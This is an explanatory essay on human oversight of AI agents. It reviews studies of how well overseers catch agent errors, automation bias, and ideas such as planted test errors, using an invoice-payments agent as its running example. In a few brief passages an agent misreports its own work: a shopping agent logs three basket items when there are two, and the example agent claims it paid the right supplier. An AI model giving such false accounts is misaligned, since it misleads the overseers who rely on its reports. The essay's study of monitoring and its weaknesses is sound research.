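# Human oversight of AI agents: does it secure transparency, accountability and trust?

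## What is human oversight of an AI agent for?

Human oversight of an AI system means watching how the system behaves and stepping in when it goes wrong. Lawmakers, ethics bodies and AI developers call for it wherever a system could do serious damage. They expect it to keep the system transparent, keep somebody accountable for what the system does, and make the system trustworthy. These benefits are separate, and oversight may well deliver some of them without the others.

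AI agents make human oversight harder. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, plans steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as browsers, code or payment systems. Older systems mostly answered questions or prepared information, whereas *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as pursuing goals by acting. A person can ignore a bad answer, but an agent may already have made a payment by the time anyone checks its work.

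Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order, looks up the supplier's bank details and pays. It handles 2,000 invoices a day. Without intervention, it would get 20 of them (1%) wrong by paying the wrong account, paying the wrong amount or paying for goods that never arrived. The organisation that built the agent is its developer ("provider" in EU law), and the company that uses it is the deployer. A clerk whose job includes watching the agent and intervening is an overseer, who may or may not also be the agent's user.

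### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, offers a working definition of human oversight. One or more people deliberately monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Their aim is "sufficiently mitigating risks" that arise when someone uses the system for a particular task. The researchers judge the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

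In this definition, "deliberate" means that somebody has assigned the overseer the job and trained them for it, so a colleague who happens to notice a duplicate payment is not overseeing the agent. "Sufficiently" allows for some errors to get through, but doesn't specify who decides how many of the 20 are tolerable. To intervene can mean correcting one payment, halting the agent, passing a case to someone more senior, or having the system retrained or redesigned.

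Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding grades of effectiveness. In a handover, a person takes the task back when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as when the agent cannot read an invoice and the clerk processes it by hand. Error detection is harder because the agent has not reported a problem, so the clerk must find the bad payment among the good ones. In the third grade, which they call synergy, the clerk must stop the bad payments and let the good ones through, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. A clerk who blocks 100 payments to catch 10 bad ones reduces the risk of bad payments but delays the money owed to 90 suppliers.

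Oversight can happen at different distances from the work. The framework has at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. The clerk holds a payment that looks odd.
- Systemic oversight deals with patterns over days or weeks. An analyst notices that the wrong payments cluster among suppliers who have recently changed banks, and has the agent changed.
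- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A compliance officer finds that the company is breaching its payment terms and orders a correction.

These layers describe roles, and one person can fill several. Writing the roles down can itself help reveal problems. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between the two.

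A second set of terms describes the person's role in the decision. People use "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely, but Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default, and the person can prevent, change or override what it does. When a clerk overseeing payments goes home early, for example, the payments wait if the clerk is in the loop and go out anyway if the clerk is on it. An influential scale of automation places "the computer acts if the human approves" just one step below "the computer gives the human limited time to veto", but Baum and Laux point out that the person's causal role changes in kind between those two steps.

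In anticipatory oversight, a person sets the agent's purposes and limits before it acts, along with the conditions under which it must refer a matter to someone, then inspects what happened and revises these terms. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving every reply would remove the benefit of delegating, while occasional reviews of overall patterns would be too coarse to capture her commitments, such as the different confidentiality she owes to students, journalists and collaborators. She therefore has to spell out those commitments in advance. The payments agent's deployer might likewise restrict it to approved suppliers and require it to refer every change of bank details to a clerk. Anticipatory oversight supplements intervention during the work, since the conditions for referral determine when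 a person steps in. Unlike in ordinary system design, the person keeps adjusting the limits while the system is in use.

Writers disagree about whether approving an agent's actions counts as overseeing it. Baum and Laux treat the human oversight that statutes require as a demanding form of the on-the-loop position, in which the person is prepared and able to intervene effectively. On that reading, a clerk who must approve each payment is part of the process, and someone else should oversee both the clerk and the agent. More commonly, writers count the approval itself as oversight, although the narrower usage draws attention to the problem that an approver can also make mistakes.

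### Transparency, accountability and trust

Transparency means that information about a system and its conduct is available in a form that a given audience can use. The payments agent may store a trace, which is a record of its steps, tool calls, stated reasons and results. An engineer can use that trace to find a fault, but a supplier who wants to know why her invoice is unpaid cannot use it.

Accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can question the actor, judge the conduct and impose consequences. In this sense, the head of the accounts department is accountable to the company's board. A good trace makes the board's questions easier to answer, but a company can keep complete records without anyone having to answer for what they show.

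Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and a system is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. Trust can easily rise without any change in trustworthiness. If errors fall at random on 1% of the invoices an agent pays, a clerk who checks 50 payments has about a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). The clerk may then feel more confident in the agent, although it is no more reliable than it was. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability at the task in hand.

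### From a list of requirements to a chain of causes

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI drew up, sets seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability. It presents transparency and accountability as separate requirements rather than as results of oversight, and each has its own means. Traceability and suitably adapted explanations serve transparency, while audits and accessible redress serve accountability. A system can therefore have human oversight and still fall short on the other six requirements.

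*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise coding agents, reviews research that connects oversight with accountability and responsibility, and finds that transparency is a common theme. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives oversight another purpose, which is to determine when an agent can act with less human approval. It assumes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends that developers relax approval requirements only as an agent demonstrates reliability.

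*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, January 2026) states the claim most fully. Edward Cheng and Alice Siu work at Stanford University, and Jeshua Cheng works at the company Inquiryon. Their Three-Pillar Model is based on driver assistance in cars. They say the public accepted each new level of automation after experience with the previous one. The pillars are transparency, accountability and trustworthiness, and they argue from each one to the next.

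People can supervise an agent only if they know what it is doing and why, so the environment it runs in must record what it does from start to finish, including each exchange with a person. Accountability, which Cheng and colleagues describe as establishing why something happened and who is responsible, depends on those records. They imagine a food-ordering agent that fails to account for a customer's allergy, with serious medical results. The customer may have been unclear, a restaurant worker may have failed to check the order, the agent may have passed on the restriction wrongly, or the underlying language model may have dropped it from a summary. Without a record of each decision, nobody can tell which of these happened. Finding the fault also shows people what to improve. As people see the agent become more reliable, they trust it more and delegate more to it.

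Human review continues throughout the loop. High-risk actions, such as large transactions, should trigger it automatically. Reviews can become less frequent as the agent proves reliable, but a person with authority must approve and document each increase in autonomy, and spot checks continue afterwards. In the payments case, the company would read the trace, discover that changed bank details cause most of the errors, and have the developer fix that step. It would let the agent pay more invoices without review only after confirming that the error rate had dropped.

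This is a sensible account of how a careful organisation might proceed, but it explains cause and effect less well. Cheng and colleagues hold that people cannot supervise an agent effectively without sufficient transparency, and Gaube and colleagues suggest that transparency may be a prerequisite of effective oversight. If so, oversight cannot be what first makes the agent transparent, though it can give a company a reason to build the records and can add the overseers' own decisions to them. The third pillar, trustworthiness, has a related problem. According to the January paper, it turns the other two pillars into "confidence and willingness to rely on autonomous systems", which describes trust. A system could inspire that confidence without deserving it.

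The paper supports the model with a framework and a demonstration in which an agent drafts group emails, coordinates approval and sends them. The log shows that the agent produced a draft and the system established that the condition for human approval had been met. The person who had started the job then asked for a different event date, and the agent went back to drafting. So the system can pause an agent, take an instruction and record both. The paper does not report how many errors reviewers caught, compare the agent with an unsupervised one, or measure whether anyone's confidence matched the agent's performance. In their October follow-up, *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) acknowledge that neither production use nor a comparative experiment has yet validated the framework.

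### What would have to be true

The argument holds only if people can detect and correct an agent's errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, recommends measuring how well overseers detect problems and intervene, how much time and mental effort they need, and how well the situation recovers. For the payments agent, the basic measure is how many of the 20 bad payments the clerk stops, compared with how many good ones are held up by mistake.

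People must also be able to see the details that matter. The same review observes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level detail. For example, a clerk could be right to approve the plan "Pay this week's approved invoices" and still not see that one account number is wrong. More information helps only if it includes the account number and the clerk has a way to know the correct one.

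Someone who could have affected the result must answer for it. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. The EDPS adds that organisations should not use a human in the process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. If the company blames a clerk who had three seconds to check each invoice, the people who set that pace still haven't explained their decision.

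Finally, people must rely on an AI agent as much as its reliability warrants. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes in its review of the evidence that people can err by accepting faulty outputs or by overriding accurate ones.

These premises depend on each other more than the argument suggests. Suppose the clerk catches only 5 of the 20 bad payments each day and the company learns of no others. Its records then show an error rate of 0.25% when the true rate is 1%. A manager who follows the Three-Pillar Model, and gives the agent more freedom on the basis of documented evidence, will act on a figure that is a quarter of the true rate. Poor detection therefore lets errors through and also makes the agent look more reliable, which weakens the case for keeping the clerk. The spot checks that Cheng and colleagues require would expose the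 gap if the checkers are better at finding errors than the clerk was, or have an independent source such as suppliers' complaints.

### Oversight as risk reduction and nothing more

A more modest view avoids much of this by requiring only that oversight reduce risk. Gaube and colleagues' definition comes close to this view, since it makes risk mitigation the goal and less harm the test of success. Sterz and colleagues also start from risk mitigation and derive from it four conditions for an effective overseer. However, they call it the main objective without claiming it is the only one. They mention accountability, trustworthiness and actual trust as possible alternatives and see no inherent conflict with their proposal.

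The strict version appeals to anyone who wants evidence, because it provides a single measure of success. If all 20 bad payments still go out, the oversight has failed, even with complete logs and a named signatory. Transparency matters insofar as it helps the clerk find errors, and trust matters insofar as misplaced trust leads to harm.

The views differ on an overseer who stops 19 of the 20 bad payments, and a few good ones, but keeps no record and gives no reasons. Measured by harm alone, this is excellent oversight. A supplier whose legitimate invoice the clerk blocked may disagree, because she has a claim to an explanation whether or not it would prevent the next mistake. A defender of the strict view can reply that her treatment is itself a harm, and Gaube and colleagues do count unfair and degrading outcomes among the risks. But the more broadly risk is defined, the harder it is to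 apply a single measure, because someone then has to decide how many wrong payments are as bad as one unexplained refusal.

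## Can people catch an AI system's errors?

According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to catch an AI system's errors and limit the harm they do. If she lacks any one of these, the other three won't make up for it.

### Four ways for an overseer to fail

An overseer has causal power if they can change the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The clerk who watches the payments agent has a pseudo-option if her "hold" button only attaches a note to a payment that the bank has already sent.

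Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. An overseer can be ignorant of many things, as long as she knows what the job requires. A clerk who checks suppliers' bank details without a verified record of them lacks this access, no matter how carefully she checks.

Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out, which includes staying focused on the work. If the clerk checks all 2,000 invoices in an eight-hour day, she has 14.4 seconds for each and meets a bad one about every 24 minutes. Sterz and colleagues hold that oversight fails if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. Replacing the clerk won't fix this, because the fault lies in the job.

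An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A clerk whose bonus depends on prompt payment has a reason to approve doubtful invoices. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to justify her decisions may make an overseer more careful, but if she must file a report after every override, she may stop overriding to avoid the paperwork.

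Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for how she does the job. Effective oversight also requires fitting intentions, because a person can be fully responsible for doing a job badly. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much a given job requires. A company can use their conditions to find where its oversight might fail, but not to estimate how many errors will get through.

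### What a detection rate means for the payments clerk

Suppose the clerk catches 70% of the agent's 20 daily errors and wrongly challenges 5% of the 1,980 correct payments. She stops 14 bad payments and misses 6. She also raises 99 false challenges, so only about 12% of her 113 challenges are justified. If each challenge takes ten minutes to resolve, a day's checking creates almost 19 hours of further work.

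| Situation | Errors caught | Errors missed | False challenges | Share of challenges that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% detection, 5% false challenges | 14 | 6 | 99 | 12% |
| 40% detection, 5% false challenges | 8 | 12 | 99 | 7% |
| 70% detection, 1% false challenges | 14 | 6 | about 20 | 41% |
| As in the top row, but the agent errs on only 0.1% of invoices | 1.4 | 0.6 | about 100 | about 1% |

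The clerk raises more false challenges than correct ones because correct payments vastly outnumber wrong ones. If she wrongly challenged 1% of correct payments instead of 5%, the share of her challenges that are right would more than triple, even if she caught no more errors. A better agent lowers that share. If the agent made a tenth as many mistakes, the company would lose less money, but nearly all her challenges would be mistaken. Her colleagues would probably start to ignore her, and she might well stop raising challenges.

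The clerk in the top row delays 99 good payments to stop 14 bad ones. Leaving aside her wages, her checks are worthwhile if a bad payment costs more than about seven times as much as a delay. A payment to a fraudster's account surely costs that much, but a small overpayment to a regular supplier may not.

### Why it is hard to watch a system that usually works

People tend to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. This tendency, called automation bias, produces two kinds of error. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes them as errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows the system despite contrary evidence. A clerk makes an error of omission when she passes an invoice because the agent did not flag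 it, and an error of commission when she approves the agent's account number despite having the right one in front of her. In the research Green reviews, both experts and novices showed the bias, and it persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

A related problem is that the clerk may become less vigilant and stop looking at all. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational for people to turn their attention to other work when a system is reliable. If nothing bad happens for a while, this habit can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness". One regular user of AI told an interviewer, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

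The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified a deeper difficulty in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). A company automates a task because the machine does it well, and then asks a person to step in when the machine does it badly. By then the person has had little practice and has lost track of what is going on. The clerk who used to match invoices to orders herself may, after a year of watching the agent do it, no longer remember that a certain supplier always bills in two parts. Green adds that checking a prediction can be harder than making one.

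In their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply this to AI agents and draw a stronger conclusion, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh work at the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi at the research institute Data & Society. They argue that a competent overseer needs knowledge of the task, awareness of what the agent is doing and the habit of critical judgement, all of which she keeps up by doing the work. Because the agent now does that work, they argue, she becomes less able to supervise it over time.

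They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signs of human approval. A tired overseer approves plans that are fluent and easy to skim, so a developer who treats her approval as evidence of success may train the agent to produce more such plans. If the developer retrained the payments agent on payments the clerk approved, every error she missed would be used as an example of a correct payment.

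The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence for it comes from systems other than agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on older automation, studies of people using chatbots, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. For agents specifically, they rely heavily on developers' own accounts of becoming less familiar with the code they review and tiring of approval requests. This evidence suggests that people who oversee agents probably lose skills, but it doesn't show how fast this happens or how many more errors they miss as a result.

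### What researchers have measured with AI agents

Most research on oversight is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Experiments in which people supervise an agent are recent and small.

The most informative study is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-six people each used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. On two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. On two, it wrote faulty code that failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. On the other two, it wrote faulty code that passed the check, which the researchers call a silent defect. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

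Participants readily dealt with the failures that the check exposed, but resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager would therefore learn little by asking employees how confident they are. Asking how thoroughly they had checked would be somewhat more informative, since participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other generally said they had been more thorough on the one they caught.

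Skill at the underlying task seems to have mattered. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than occasional users, which is evidence against the idea that people become good overseers simply by getting used to agents. They did no worse either, so the result doesn't show that agents erode skill. To test Mitchell and colleagues' claim, researchers would have to measure the same overseers before and after months of supervision, but these participants came for a single session.

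The 39% is close to the 40% row in the table above, but it can't be applied directly to invoices. Results varied from 8% on one programming task to 75% on another. Participants had minutes for each task, while the clerk has seconds, and a third of their tasks contained a silent defect, compared with 1% of the invoices. Those two differences suggest that the clerk would do worse. But an experienced clerk who knows the suppliers has an advantage over a laboratory volunteer.

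People also miss errors when the agent's task is an everyday one. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to run three jobs at once with an agent that operates a web browser. The participants could edit its plan, take over the browser and approve consequential actions. Excluding runs that failed for technical reasons or lack of time, 16 of 31 attempts ended with a wrong result. One of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket went wrong, compared with ten of twelve attempts to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In the failed pizza order, the agent wrote in its log that the basket held three items when it held two, and the participant believed the log.

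*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports on three real experiments in which a person worked alongside several AI agents and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. These percentages are not comparable with the 39% from the programming study, because agents also caught errors, which the person then didn't need to find. The analysis also traces corrections, so it doesn't count mistakes that nobody noticed. Agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense. A payments clerk might similarly be more useful checking whether purchases make sense than comparing digits in account numbers.

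### What happens when people have the last word

There is far more evidence on people who receive an AI system's advice and then decide for themselves. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results from different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances in standard deviations.

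People working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when the person was the stronger of the two (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

In one study, an AI alone was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, human oversight is likely to work less well when the AI outperforms its overseers.

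In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers examine whether their earlier findings hold for generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They report results as of 26 October 2026 from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. The result is more credible because it points the same way as the 2024 review, which people compiled by hand.

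Neither meta-analysis measures oversight directly. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. A clerk watching an agent that pays unless she intervenes has a different job. Measures such as accuracy also usually count all errors equally, but an overseer is there to prevent the serious ones. If the clerk in the earlier example, who catches 70% of errors, simply blocked every payment she challenged, the number of wrong outcomes would rise from 20 to 105 (6 bad payments made and 99 good ones refused). Measured by accuracy, she would have made things much worse, even if she had saved the company a lot of money. The results also vary so widely between experiments that an average is little help in predicting how well oversight will work in a particular office.

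In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminates, which is closer to what legislators have in mind. In summer 2023 they recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task or played a game that tested whether they would repay money.

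The researchers assigned 460 participants to decide alone, 474 to receive recommendations from a "fair" AI and 477 from a "generic" one. The fair AI ignored gender and nationality, while the generic AI used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. Participants knew which AI they had, and the researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

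Participants followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair AI removed that bias, while the generic AI reversed it and also shifted choices against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. Participants' own preferences for one type of applicant over another influenced their choices as much with AI as without it.

Automation bias does not explain this well, because even when an AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either AI throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants were reluctant to take a machine's advice (algorithm aversion) and overrode it partly to suit their own preferences. These results suggest that people can trust a system too little and still fail to resist its bias.

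Participants were paid according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and received nothing for treating applicants equally. The experiment therefore shows less about people whose employers reward fairness, but many real overseers face similar incentives. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair, and asked for better guidance on when to overrule an AI. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power and much of the relevant information, but their intentions did not fit the task of preventing discrimination.

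### Green's case against relying on overseers

Governments had written human oversight into policy well before most of these experiments. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts on the use of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion. Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", which generally means the official can overrule the algorithm, understands it and weighs all the relevant information.

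Green's main objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp the algorithm's output. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake, frequently overriding recommendations to release defendants and so detaining more people. In his view, requiring oversight to be meaningful works little better, because the right to overrule an algorithm does not give people the ability to tell when they should, and explanations of its output have often failed to help.

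Green also objects that human oversight makes it easier to adopt an algorithm that nobody should use. Officials who would never let a flawed system decide alone feel safe using it when a person makes the final decision, and that person may later take the blame. He finds the most circular reasoning in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the tool in sentencing if they kept their discretion, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green replies that the tool can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

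His alternative is institutional oversight, which puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants the algorithm. The agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the agency must consider how reliable the algorithm is and how much the decision calls for judgement about individual circumstances. If it proposes human oversight, it must show that the oversight works and keep monitoring the results after launch. Ideally, it would test the oversight with lay people in a laboratory and then with the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body then reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval.

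Green wrote before AI agents were widely used, and his evidence mostly concerns tools that predict or recommend. He also uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. His criticism therefore doesn't apply to an analyst who studies a month of an agent's payments and has the agent changed, or to a manager who bars it from paying new suppliers. Some of the evidence he cites also shows people catching errors. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening algorithm's mistakes.

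Even so, much of Green's proposal would suit the payments agent. Matching an invoice to an order requires little discretion, so if the agent proves reliable, his scheme would let it do most of the work under light supervision. A private company has no electorate, but its board or auditors could demand the same evidence that the clerk catches errors, though many companies would find they had never collected any.

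### Can a company make its overseers better?

Defenders of oversight can accept most of this evidence and reply that the jobs studied were badly designed. Sterz and colleagues list features that help, including working intervention controls, manageable workloads and training that includes practice on faulty outputs. Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. For example, a company could have its clerks process invoices by hand one day a fortnight so that they remember what a normal invoice looks like.

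Some of these measures have experimental support. Green accepts that people make better use of an algorithm when they must reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a short list of answers that contains the right one with a known probability. If the list has one entry, the system proceeds, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. People who chose from such lists were more accurate on certain tasks. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI also did better together when they divided the work between them, although this is a correlation across experiments and may reflect other differences. Sterz and colleagues report inconsistent benefits from training people and from showing them the system's confidence. Most of this research concerns single decisions rather than agents that take many steps.

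A redesigned interface can also make overseers more confident when they are wrong, without making them much more accurate overall. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. The twelve people who tested it found errors faster than with the ordinary display. Their overall accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but it gives no reason to assume there was one.

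Feedback looks more promising. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. But everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain the rise. Participants did best with the defects that the automatic check exposed, which suggests that a company should turn as many silent errors as it can into visible ones. For example, software can compare every account number with a verified list and show the clerk any mismatch. This is sound engineering, but it supports only the narrower claim that people act on a clear warning. The clerk must still find, unaided, the errors that no one thought to write a check for, which is Bainbridge's problem again.

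Mitchell and colleagues also suggest testing overseers' attention with planted errors, which they call canaries. The company would add known mistakes to the agent's output, with a safeguard to stop the money leaving, and check whether the clerk caught them. If she started to miss them, the company could give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her.

Little evidence supports this as a way of keeping people alert. The closest comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If a visible failure does sharpen attention, the effect may wear off within a single task. But those 11 cases came from only six people, and participants who had already encountered a visible failure did no better overall than those who had not.

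Planted errors measure detection more convincingly, because the company knows how many there are. If the clerk who stops only 5 of the 20 bad payments also catches a quarter of the planted errors, the company can infer that her 5 genuine catches are about a quarter of a total of roughly 20. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, and a company can plant only the kinds of mistake it has thought of. A precise estimate also takes weeks. With five planted errors a day, a clerk who catches 70% of them in a five-day week might have a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 88%. After four weeks the range narrows to about 61% to 79%. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer may be tempted to use the scores against the clerk instead of asking whether 14 seconds per invoice was enough.

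## Does oversight make an agent's conduct visible?

Supporters of oversight can argue that a duty to oversee an agent makes it more transparent. A company that must have someone who can catch the agent's errors must also give that person the information she needs, and it will demand that information from the developer. Without this pressure, the developer may not provide it. Passi and Singh (2026) observe in *The Oversight Fallacy* that the market often rewards agents for finishing tasks smoothly rather than for doing work that people can inspect.

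But a company can appoint an overseer and tell her very little about the agent. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the agent can do, can observe what it is doing and have control over how it works. In the agent systems they observed, developers mostly provided ways to intervene and did less to help people understand and observe the agent, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. If a developer only added an "Approve" button to the payments agent, the clerk would still not know which payments to approve.

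Oversight requires some transparency to begin with, but the two can then reinforce each other. A clerk who cannot tell where the agent found an account number can ask for the source. Once she has it, she catches more errors and learns what else to ask for, but she will only ask for what she knows is missing. A duty to oversee is more likely to produce useful information if it specifies which errors the overseer must be able to detect and someone tests whether she can. A company that only has to appoint an overseer may record a name and produce no other information.

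### One wrong payment and three audiences

Suppose the company buys leaflets from Northgate Print and wall paint from Northgate Paint. It owes Northgate Print €4,800. The agent searches the supplier list for "Northgate", picks the wrong entry and sends the money to Northgate Paint. It then reports that it has paid Northgate Print.

There are four things to know about this payment: the agent's capacities and limits, the steps it took, its reasons for taking them, and the outcome. People can know any one of these without knowing the others. The clerk, the unpaid supplier and an outside auditor also need different information about each.

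| | Clerk overseeing the agent | Owner of Northgate Print | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacities and limits | A warning that the agent confuses similar names | That an AI agent handles her invoices and can make mistakes | Test results for the version of the agent in use |
| Steps taken | The account number and where the agent found it | What went wrong, in plain words | The whole trace, and what the clerk saw and did |
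| Reasons | Why the agent took the two names for one supplier | An explanation that a person at the company stands behind | The agent's stated reasons, and other evidence to test them against |
| State of the world | Whether the bank has sent the money | That the money went elsewhere, and when she will be paid | Statements from the bank, including for payments nobody complained about |

No single document will serve the clerk, the auditor and the owner of Northgate Print. The clerk has only seconds, and most of this information is useless to her once the money has gone. The auditor can take days, but shouldn't have to rely on records the company selected. The owner needs far less detail, and has no right to see Northgate Paint's bank details, which the auditor may need.

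The argument from a duty to oversee covers only the clerk, whose screen may show everything she needs while the supplier is told nothing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that an agent can affect people who neither authorised nor operate it, and that these people need their own ways to be notified, contest its actions and obtain a remedy. In *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems*, Bates, Kennedy, Medina Perea and two colleagues (2024) describe their difficulties in explaining public sector data systems in words and pictures, and propose accounts that are relevant and useful to diverse publics. For the supplier, that might be a short letter with a telephone number.

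### Seeing a system and governing it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) question the idea that making a system visible makes it governable. They describe the reasoning behind this idea, in which people observe a system, gain insight from what they see, and so acquire the knowledge to govern it and hold it accountable. They list ten limitations of this ideal. Several concern the step from seeing to understanding, and others concern the step from understanding to governing.

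People can look inside a system and still not understand it. Ananny and Crawford give the example of image-recognition systems that mislabelled people with dark skin or failed to detect their faces. The engineers had complete access but could not say precisely where the problem lay. Some systems also keep changing as they take in new data, so a full description soon goes out of date. An organisation can also hide important records by disclosing so many that nobody can find them.

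People can also understand a system and still be unable to change it. Exposure works on those who fear its consequences, but Ananny and Crawford argue that powerful interests may not fear them. They cite the data broker industry, which has so far withstood calls for transparency. They also object that the ideal of transparency leaves individuals to find and interpret the information, as if everyone had the time and skill. If the information leads to no change, it may only make people more cynical.

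Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system instead of only inside it. By a system they mean people and institutions as well as code and data. An engineer who looked only inside the payments agent might discover why it confused the two Northgates. Looking across the system would also mean asking why the supplier list had no unique identifiers and who decided that 14 seconds was long enough to check an invoice.

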